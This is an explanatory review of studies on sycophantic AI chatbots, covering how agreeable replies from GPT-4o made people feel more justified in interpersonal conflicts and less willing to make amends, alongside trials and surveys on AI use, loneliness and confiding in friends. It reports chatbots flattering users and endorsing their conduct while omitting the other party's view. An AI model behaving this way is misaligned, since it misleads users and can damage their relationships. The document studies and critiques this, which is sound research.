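Study 2a used four posts from r/AmITheAsshole on which the community had ruled against the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. In one, someone whose wife was six weeks pregnant told their parents the news at a family Christmas. The poster's brother was hosting, and his wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. She found out about the announcement and cried for the rest of Christmas. In another, a fifteen-year-old announced at her birthday dinner, in front of her mother, that her aunt was the one who had raised her.

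Each of the 804 participants read one scenario as if they were the poster, without learning Reddit's verdict, and then read one reply. The agreeable reply was GPT-4o's own. In the Christmas case, it assured the poster that they had been as cautious as possible and should not feel guilty. For the disapproving reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the Reddit commenter's arguments in the same style. This reply called the announcement inconsiderate and said such insensitivity was probably one reason the sister-in-law did not feel close to the family.

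Participants next wrote a message to the other person in the scenario. Then they rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends (their repair intention).

People who read the agreeable reply felt 2.04 points, or about 62%, more in the right. Their intention to make amends was 1.45 points, or about 28%, lower.

Half of the replies had a plain, machine-like style, and the other half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there." The friendly tone alone made no detectable difference to either result, at least in a single message, although training a model to be warm can also make it more agreeable.

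### The same reply from a person

Study 2b used the plain replies again with 801 new participants. An AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told the rest that an AI had. Agreeable replies again made people feel more in the right (by 1.53 points, or 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 1.03 points, or 21%). The label had no significant effect on either measure, and it did not significantly change the influence of the agreeable reply.

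People rated the reply as better when they thought a person had written it, and they rated their trust in the writer's integrity about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 7. But they were no more swayed by the reply than when they thought it came from an AI.

This suggests that the harm comes from what the reply says or leaves out, not from a machine having written it. Hannah's colleague Dana, who always takes her side, could apparently do about as much damage as a chatbot. However, the experiment doesn't show that agreement from a human and from an AI has exactly the same effect. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, it could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

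Study 2b also does not show that an AI is as good an audience as a person. Participants did not tell anyone their story, so they had no reason to prepare for a listener's judgment. In Hannah's case, the experiment corresponds to Martin's answer on Saturday, but not to the week she spent expecting it. It supports the claim that missing pushback affects people's judgment, but it did not test the effect of expecting to be judged.

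Agreeable replies had a stronger effect on how right people felt, and on their willingness to make amends, if they saw the writer as objective. But the researchers measured this impression instead of varying it, so people who already thought they were in the right may have seen the writer as objective because the writer agreed with them.

### Eight turns about a real conflict

Study 3 is closer to what Hannah did. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and ended up with 800 who had experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or telling a friend's crush about the friend's feelings. The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts in which either side might have a case.

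Participants described their conflict to one of two versions of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight turns. One version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite. Both were meant to be polite and empathic. In examples that The Decoder reproduced, the agreeable AI praised how a user had communicated after not inviting a sister. The disapproving AI told a user that leaving out a brother was unjustified and pressed the user to consider the brother's view.

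The agreeable version was realistic. Given the same conversations, the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeable version's than to the disapproving version's.

People who had talked to the agreeable AI felt 1.04 points (25%) more in the right, and their repair intention was 0.49 points (10%) lower. The table shows approximate averages for all three experiments, calculated from the reported differences and percentages. The effect sizes (d) are also approximate, calculated from the reported margins of error.

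| Experiment | Felt in the right, disapproving reply | Felt in the right, agreeable reply | d | Repair intention, disapproving reply | Repair intention, agreeable reply | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (scenario) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 2b (scenario) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 (own conflict) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 |

The averages are more informative than the percentages, because the percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 6, the 25% increase in Study 3 would be 33%.

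People who heard agreement felt about equally right in all three experiments, at just over 5 out of 7. The gap shrank in Study 3 mainly because the disapproving AI had less effect there. Even after eight turns with an AI that called their behaviour unacceptable, people on average rated themselves slightly more right than wrong. Participants in the other two experiments probably accepted criticism more easily because they were only pretending to be the person criticised.

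The effect on repair in Study 3 is also fairly small. The average person who talked to the disapproving AI was more willing to make amends than about 60% of those who talked to the agreeable one. Both groups still leaned towards making amends.

A bigger difficulty is knowing which group judged better. In the scenarios, Reddit users had ruled against the poster, so by that standard participants who felt they were in the right were mistaken. In Study 3, no outsider had ruled on the conflicts. Some participants had probably done little wrong, and the disapproving AI would have criticised them anyway. If it persuaded them to apologise unnecessarily, their higher repair intention was also a mistake.

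The results held when the researchers accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI, so they do not seem to come from a few impressionable people. But all participants lived in the United States. Mikel Galar of the Public University of Navarra called the evidence solid in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, but wanted to see it tested on more varied groups. The conversations were also short, and Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer people talk to them.

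### Added praise or missing criticism?

Because Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable AI with a disapproving one, the gap between them combines two effects:

total gap = (agreeable − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

In Study 3, people's ratings of how much they felt in the right were about 5.2 after talking with the agreeable AI and 4.2 after talking with the disapproving one. We can't tell how much of this difference came from the agreement and how much from the criticism, because the experiment had no neutral group and people rated themselves only after the chat. If a neutral conversation would have left them at 5.0, the agreement raised their rating by only 0.2 points and the criticism lowered it by 0.8. If it would have left them at 4.4, the agreement raised their rating by 0.8 points and the criticism lowered it by 0.2.

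Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. That explanation is reasonable but also worrying, because if people take a lack of objection as approval, a chatbot could encourage Hannah without telling her she was right.

The missing group matters if the question is whether an agreeable AI does harm, because answering that requires knowing how people would have judged without it. A comparison with a critic makes more sense for finding out what Hannah loses when nobody objects. But the disapproving AI is a poor substitute for Martin. Few friends would spend eight turns insisting that Hannah had behaved unacceptably. Martin thinks that cutting off a sister over two thousand dollars is mad, but he might agree that Beth should have repaid the loan before going on holiday.

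Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a similar doubt about comparing AI with online commenters in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the letter. In their response, Cheng and colleagues left open whether people closer to the user would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

### A comparison with a neutral AI

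Ibrahim and colleagues made the missing comparison in a preregistered study with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to an agreeable AI blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to a neutral AI did, and they were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. Two of the researchers, Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also worked on the experiments that found harm.

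To keep the neutral AI neutral, the team generated its replies without instructions to take a side, then removed any approving language that remained. If the team split the participants evenly between the two AIs, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.17 or more, so a large effect on blame or perspective-taking is unlikely.

This result is compatible with Study 3 because the two studies measured different things. Hannah could become surer that she was right to be angry without blaming Beth more. She could also understand how Beth felt and still not want to apologise. But the result weakens the case that agreement in itself distorts how people see a conflict, and it suggests that much of the gap in Study 3 may have come from the criticism.

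It could also mean that a neutral AI is not much better than an agreeable one. If people treat a neutral reply as approval, both could mislead them equally, and a comparison between the two would show no difference. A group that talked to nobody would help settle this.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral AI. Those who had the agreeable one rated it higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). Confidence may matter as much as blame when someone is about to send an angry message.

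*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* does include a control group, although it studied economic decisions instead of quarrels. It tested whether a chatbot pushed people with opposing initial leanings further apart. An ordinary chatbot brought them closer together, even though it was somewhat sycophantic. It was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't. In a version made more agreeable, that gap rose to 58.7 points, and the chatbot no longer brought people closer together. On average, its users made much the same choices as the control group.

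If quarrels work the same way, an agreeable AI would leave Hannah about as angry and as certain as she was before the conversation. It would not make her judgment worse, but she would miss the improvement she could have got from a listener who brought up more of Beth's side. However, money decisions are a poor guide to family quarrels, because people rarely need to feel morally justified in an investment.

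### Leaving out the other person

Cheng and colleagues analyzed the conversations from Study 3 to explore why agreeable replies might make people less willing to make amends. They had GPT-4o label whether each of the AI's replies mentioned the other person and whether it raised that person's perspective, and two experts checked a sample of the labels. The agreeable AI raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving AI.

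This fits what happened to Hannah, whose chatbot said nothing about why Beth might have needed a holiday. People who think only about their own side have less reason to apologise. But the analysis was exploratory rather than preregistered, and it describes the AI's replies, not the users' thoughts. The pattern is also unsurprising given the instructions, because an AI told to argue that someone behaved badly will usually point to the person they hurt.

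The study of 1,099 people also gives reason to doubt that leaving out the other side is the main cause. If it were, people should have considered the other person more after talking to an AI that presents several perspectives, but the study found no detectable increase. Perhaps Beth's point of view is easy to ignore unless whoever mentions it also says that Hannah was wrong, as Martin did.

An experiment could separate the two by having one AI explain Beth's likely reasons without judging Hannah, and another tell Hannah she was wrong without mentioning Beth's reasons. If the first worked about as well as the second, an assistant could provide most of the benefit of pushback without much of the unpleasantness.

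### Flattery with a warning

People might discount agreement if they knew the AI was prone to it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,610 people. They had the same kind of eight-turn chat as in Study 3, and all of them talked to the agreeable AI. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. The next warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the last added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

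The two stronger warnings made people trust the AI a little less and see it as slightly less objective. They did not reliably change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. For the warning about agreement, the effect sizes were −0.08 and +0.06 respectively, and neither differed significantly from zero. The mild banner had no measurable effect, which fits Study 2b, where the AI label made no difference.

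The researchers decided beforehand that an improvement below 0.15 would not matter. For feeling in the right, the margins of error for the two stronger warnings extend to about 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. The experiment also does not repeat the original comparison, because nobody talked to a disapproving AI.

Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the original experiments, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but do not know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic." The strongest banner told people something close to that, but it did not help much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change what people think of the AI but not how understood and cared for they feel. Warnings may also do little because they give people no new information about their quarrel. Hannah might believe that her chatbot flatters everyone and still not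 know that Beth had lost two shifts a week.

### Would they have apologised?

In the scenario experiments, participants wrote messages to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. These figures don't show what people do after a real quarrel, and neither does Study 3, where participants rated their willingness to make amends but did not write to the person they had fallen out with.

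The people who apologised were apologising for something they had not done, to somebody they had never met. Participants in Study 2a were also asked to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong" just after reading a reply that answered this question. Some may have repeated the reply without being persuaded. Even so, half of those told they were not in the wrong admitted some fault.

Writing the message before rating themselves may also have widened the gap in people's ratings. Someone who has just explained to an imaginary sister-in-law why they were right has taken a position, and in Tetlock's experiments, people who had to defend a position thought about it more narrowly. This could partly explain why the effects were larger in the scenarios than in the live chat, where nobody wrote a message before the ratings.

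Study 3's evidence about repair consists of three statements that begin with "I should." People can agree that they should apologise and never do it, because they are embarrassed or the other person has stopped answering. The conflicts were also in the past, so some participants may have apologised long ago. The half-point gap in what people think they should do could easily be smaller in what they actually do, and it might disappear.

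The ratings are still worth taking seriously. People seldom apologise for something they believe was right, so a change in that belief could affect what they do later, even if not on the same day. Participants also gave the ratings after a conversation about their own lives, with a model that behaved much like the ones people use.

None of these experiments measured a real apology. Researchers could recruit people in the middle of a quarrel, let them talk to an agreeable, neutral or disapproving AI or to nobody, and ask them a week or two later what they had said to the other person. With permission, they could ask the other person too. Such a study would raise an ethical problem, because an AI told to take sides could damage a real relationship. In Study 3, the researchers told participants afterwards that they had assigned the AI's opinion. That was responsible, but it would have made any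 later difference in behaviour hard to interpret.

Because of another limit, the chat experiments may understate the harm. Both AIs in Study 3 had instructions not to suggest an action or a message unless the user asked about one. Ordinary chatbots have no such rule, and many people open one because they want help with what to write. Hannah was already angry at eleven o'clock, and the chatbot may not have made her angrier. But it gave her a smoother draft of her message, and twenty minutes later she had sent it.

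## Does confiding in an AI replace confiding in people?

Talking to AI seems to reduce the time people spend with other people, and an agreeable AI makes them slightly more inclined to take a problem to it instead of to a friend. But no trial appears to have measured the effect that matters most for social accountability, which is whether people who confide in an AI tell their friends less about their problems.

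Martin can correct what the chatbot told Hannah only if he hears about the quarrel. She could spend all Saturday with him and never mention Beth, because she feels she has already dealt with the quarrel. She would then never hear his objections or have any reason to prepare for them. A study that counted only the hours she spent with friends would find no change.

### Having talked enough

In research described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people value understanding, care and validation more from someone close to them than from an AI, but their second study suggests that an agreeable AI provides these too. After discussing a personal situation, people rated the agreeable AI higher than a neutral one for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for validation (d = 0.73), but about equally for practical advice.

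The third study tested whether this support affects how people feel about talking to the people they confide in. In it, 592 participants described a situation they wanted advice on and named the person they would normally ask. They then talked to either an agreeable or a neutral AI and rated how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (d = 0.18). Both effects were somewhat stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

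These effects are small. At a d of 0.26, the average person in the agreeable group felt more finished with the subject than about 60% of the neutral group. The study also ended before anyone spoke to their confidant. People who feel they have talked enough may still bring the subject up a few days later, especially if the friend asks. Martin probably would ask, because he has likely heard about the quarrel from Beth.

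The comparison with a neutral AI also doesn't measure the effect of talking to any AI at all. If a neutral chatbot satisfied much of Hannah's wish to talk, the full effect on Saturday would be larger than these figures. If it instead frustrated her and she went to Martin sooner, part of the difference would come from the neutral AI.

### Three weeks of advice

In their fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The analysis covered 1,364 people. Participants in the AI groups were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they chose from a list of 16. The researchers built the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most harm there. About 84% of people in the AI groups completed all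 12 conversations.

Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. People who used the agreeable AI still preferred friends and family, but only slightly. Their preference was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a 7-point scale. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The table compares the two groups on this and other measures.

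| Outcome | Agreeable versus neutral AI (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI relative to close others | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

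Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the agreeable group and 5.70 in the neutral group, so both groups were fairly content. Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable group was less satisfied because their friends compared poorly with the AI. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their AI. In the agreeable group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction in a statistical model.

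This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the gap on its own. Someone who was already annoyed with their friends might have been both less satisfied with them and more impressed by the AI. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, planned but not one of the main tests, so this result needs repeating. The result on whom people would ask is somewhat firmer because it was one of the four main outcomes.

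The trial suggests that an agreeable AI competes with friends slightly more than a neutral one does, but it can't show whether people who talked to either AI confided in their friends less than they otherwise would have. The no-AI group should have been the most useful one for judging this. However, its members completed only the first and last surveys, so they didn't give the ratings of preference, satisfaction and time with others that the researchers collected during the three weeks. The paper's main text reports no comparison with that group on any outcome.

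All of these studies used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o with no memory between conversations. A newer model might have a weaker effect because it flatters less, or a stronger one because it retains information about the user. The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, although those people might be expected to be the quickest to replace friends with an AI.

In a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026, *Tailored to you*) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the AI knew nothing about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. People who used the first two versions became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those who used the third did not.

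Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to treat an AI with a ready-made profile as a substitute for a person because it seems more like a machine than an AI that remembers yesterday's conversation. But this doesn't explain why people also became less comfortable asking others after using the version that remembered nothing. The difference between that version and the profile version was statistically significant for asking experts but not for asking friends. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the drop could have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

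### Dinners alone

Two other trials compared people who used AI more with people who used it less, and both found changes in how much company people had. In the larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often.

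*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article by Osmonbekov (2026), describes a trial with 12,365 participants. It reports that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out two opposing predictions. AI might help people cope and so strengthen their relationships, or it might be a convenient alternative to those relationships. To test these predictions, the researchers planned to use counts of how many lunches and dinners people ate alone over the past week, and how often they met friends or relatives from outside the household. These counts rely on memory, but they are much closer to behaviour than ratings of whom people would like to ask.

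The increase in solitary dinners could still be tiny. With its planned final sample of 8,000, the study was expected to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations, far below what researchers usually call a small effect. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the harm. People in the AI group went over their worries every day for a month, which might have made them withdraw even if they had written in a diary instead. They were also following instructions, and people who choose to turn to an AI may react differently.

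According to the plan, when people discuss a conflict with an AI, it may take their side and so reinforce a grievance. This would matter a great deal to Hannah. Fréget told Fortune he could imagine such reinforcement, or prolonged rumination, in some cases leaving a person less inclined to go out or call somebody, but he did not present this as a finding.

The second trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt less lonely (p = 0.03) than the one-day control group. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

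Few of these people had used ChatGPT mainly as a confidant, and about 84% had used it most often for productivity. In written comments, participants described asking people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI. They knew which group they were in, so some may have made an effort to see people, but asking a colleague instead of a chatbot is a simple and plausible explanation.

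Losing this kind of practical contact could also reduce confiding. Small's research suggests that people often tell their troubles to whoever happens to be there. If Hannah asks a chatbot how to fix her boiler instead of calling Martin, she misses a conversation in which she might have mentioned Beth. This is an inference, because neither trial reports what people talked about when they met, but it suggests that using AI for everyday tasks could weaken social accountability even for people who never confide in it.

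### Different kinds of AI

Trials that assign people to different kinds of AI have not clearly shown that any one kind is worse for their social lives. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

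After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions and people who had talked to the cold ones scored about the same on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, and given the margin of error, a difference larger than about 0.10 is unlikely. But the warm versions increased attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised that interest by 7.5 points.

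Over the month, people enjoyed the warm versions less but felt sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. These people might eventually see less of their friends, but a month was too short to show it. Warmth is also different from agreement, so the trial did not directly test the kind of chatbot Hannah used.

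OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, through text or one of two voices, and had personal, practical or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were less lonely by the end but also socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to the chatbot. Of 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

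People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Phang and colleagues also compared the versions people were assigned, adjusting for how long they used them. People assigned either of the two voices were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, although heavy users of the more distant, professional voice socialised less. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the version could have affected how long people used it.

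The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* offers some evidence for this. It surveyed more than 2,000 adults over a year and found that people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more.

### A poor substitute for company

If an AI relieved loneliness as well as a friend does, people would have less reason to seek out friends. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested this on 296 first-semester university students in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen first-year student, another texted a supportive chatbot, and a third wrote a short journal entry. Texting the chatbot relieved loneliness no better than writing in the journal. Only the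 students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show care in return when they were texting a person. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that they were also more likely to keep up the routine after the study if their partner had been a person. These students did not turn from people to the chatbot, at least when the person was their own age, was also new and probably wanted a friend.

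Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long experiment, people felt less lonely just after each conversation than just before it. Brief relief could be enough to stop someone from calling a friend that evening, even if the loneliness returns. They can't compare that slight relief with how they would have felt after a month of calling friends instead.

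### Company and confidences

The French and ChatGPT trials are evidence of displacement in behaviour, but they measured time spent with other people rather than confiding. Participants may also have confided less, or they may have skipped some casual socialising and still confided in their closest friends as much as before. The evidence on preference is more relevant, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked specifically about personal advice. However, the effect they found is small, and people who say they would ask an AI may still ask a friend.

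Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreeable AI did not reduce time with others. This is compatible with the French result, because both of the groups they compared were using AI. Together, the trials suggest that the amount of AI use affects people's social contact more than the AI's manner does. If so, making chatbots less agreeable could improve the advice people get without increasing their time with friends. This reading is tentative, because only two trials support the claim about the amount of use, and they studied different uses of AI.

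None of these trials tracked whom people told about a particular problem. Researchers could ask people to list their current worries, then ask a month later whom they had told about each one and whether they had done so before acting on it.

People often act on what an AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following it. By then, the people who had discussed personal problems had no better well-being than the hobby group.

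Much of this advice was probably harmless, and people may exaggerate how well they follow advice. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the agreeable AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than the other AI groups did, and the advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Luettgau and colleagues do not report whether their participants talked to anyone else before acting. That hardly matters if someone has decided to go to bed earlier, but if someone is about to cut off a sister, a friend's objection is far more useful before the message is sent than after.

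## What do studies of companion-app users show?

Unlike randomised trials, which ask people to use an AI for a few weeks, surveys and user studies cover people who chose to use one, sometimes for years. They suggest that about one American adult in ten turns to chatbots for emotional support, but that few prefer them to friends and family. People who use companion apps for company also tend to be less happy. Hardly any of this research measured judgment, so it is better evidence about who might lose social accountability as a check on their judgment than about whether they lose it.

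### How many people confide in AI?

The most reliable figures for adults probably come from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 Americans in February 2026. About half of adults use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), while 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, about one in five get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

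Other surveys give much higher numbers, often because they count more kinds of use. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users." This group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which about two-thirds of the group reported. Only 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had turned to AI when they felt lonely. Those figures equal about 10% and 5% of all online adults (0.27 × 0.38 and 0.27 × 0.20), which is close to Pew's results.

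Some estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health are hard to believe. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a December 2025 survey of 507 adults in which 53.6% used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Two months later, Pew found that only about half of adults used chatbots for anything.

Definitions matter even more in surveys of teenagers. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Their survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want," which included ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). In a Pew survey a few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked teenagers about particular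 uses and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Newer surveys show that AI use is very common among young people, but they don't always show what young people use it for. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that four out of five teens use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support, but this figure doesn't separate the two uses.

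Two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21 covered confiding more directly. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) asked 1,058 young people whether they had sought advice or help from AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked 1,009 young people a similar question in November 2025. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows.

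| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Young people who had asked AI for such advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Share of those users who did so at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Monthly users as a share of all young people | 8.6% | 8.2% |

The share of young people who had ever asked for advice rose by almost half, but the share who asked regularly hardly changed. Most of the growth seems to have come from those who tried it once or ask only occasionally. The comparison is rough because the wording differed slightly and the second survey included fewer than 200 users. Of those users, 5.8% asked for advice daily or almost daily, which is about 1% of all young people.

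### Who relies mainly on AI?

Few surveys measure whether users confide in a chatbot instead of other people, although the worry about lost accountability is mostly about this behavior, which is very different from asking a chatbot for advice now and then.

The Elon survey asked 1,000 AI companion users whether they would rather talk with AI or with friends and family. Most (59%) preferred friends and family, 27% valued both about equally, and 11% preferred AI. That 11% is about 3% of all online adults. But the question was about conversation in general, and people who prefer AI for that may still take a serious problem to a friend, while people who prefer their friends may not want to tell them about an affair.

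Most people who confide in AI also seem to have someone else to talk to. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025) reports a poll of 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. In it, 74% said they would have somebody else to talk to if they could no longer use a chatbot, and 17% said they would not.

A much larger Gallup study had a similar result. It surveyed more than 16,000 young people in different parts of the world and found that 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Since only about 7% lacked such a friendship, at least 26% must have had both, which is nearly four in five of those with an AI companion.

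But people with close friends do not necessarily confide in them. In the Elon survey, 39% of AI companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. One user never talks to friends about arguments with a boyfriend over sex, but writes to ChatGPT, which "validates my feelings with reasoning." Another told a chatbot about a relationship and asked "what did I do wrong?" Some people evidently go to a chatbot looking for criticism, though we can't tell how many from a few selected comments.

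McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody they were doing so. They may still have talked to someone about the problem itself. A student might discuss a breakup with a friend without mentioning ChatGPT, for example. The friend could still object to a bad decision, but would not know that ChatGPT had already endorsed it.

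Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than average to have asked a chatbot (27.7% versus 19.2%). This suggests that many use AI as well as human help, although people with more problems would be more likely to seek both.

### The early Replika studies

Early studies of companion apps relied largely on interviews and surveys of people who used Replika. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion users' Reddit posts, Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed relationships with chatbots over time and found that users went through stages of self-disclosure and attachment. Bethanie Maples and colleagues studied loneliness and suicide among students who used such chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists that work among several studies suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness and help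 people feel heard.

Linnea Laestadius and colleagues were more worried about emotional dependence. Some Replika users thought of the chatbot as a partner with emotional needs, which gave them what *The Rise of AI Companions* calls an illusory sense of mutual obligation. (This is a 2025 study of Character.AI users that happens to share its title with the Elon report.)

This sense of obligation complicates the idea that people feel answerable to nobody when they talk to an AI, but feeling responsible for a chatbot is different from expecting to justify oneself to it. A user might apologise to Replika for three days of silence without expecting it to ask whether they had treated their sister fairly. In the Elon survey, only 17% of AI companion users often or sometimes felt judged after talking to AI.

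Early researchers asked mostly about attachment, support and loneliness. Their methods suited those questions, because interviews can show how users understand a relationship with a chatbot. Interviews are much less useful for finding out whether the relationship has made someone's decisions worse, because other people may notice this before the user does.

### A year on Character.AI

The 2025 study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also shared their chats. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Counting only the people who give companionship as their main reason could therefore miss many who have come to treat a chatbot as a companion.

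People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to it. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used it mainly for companionship. Those who did included some people with plenty of friends, and many people with few friends used the app for other reasons.

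*The Rise of AI Companions* found that people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being overall. But those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily or told it a lot about themselves. The paper found no evidence that using the app for companionship weakened the link between having a small social network and lower well-being.

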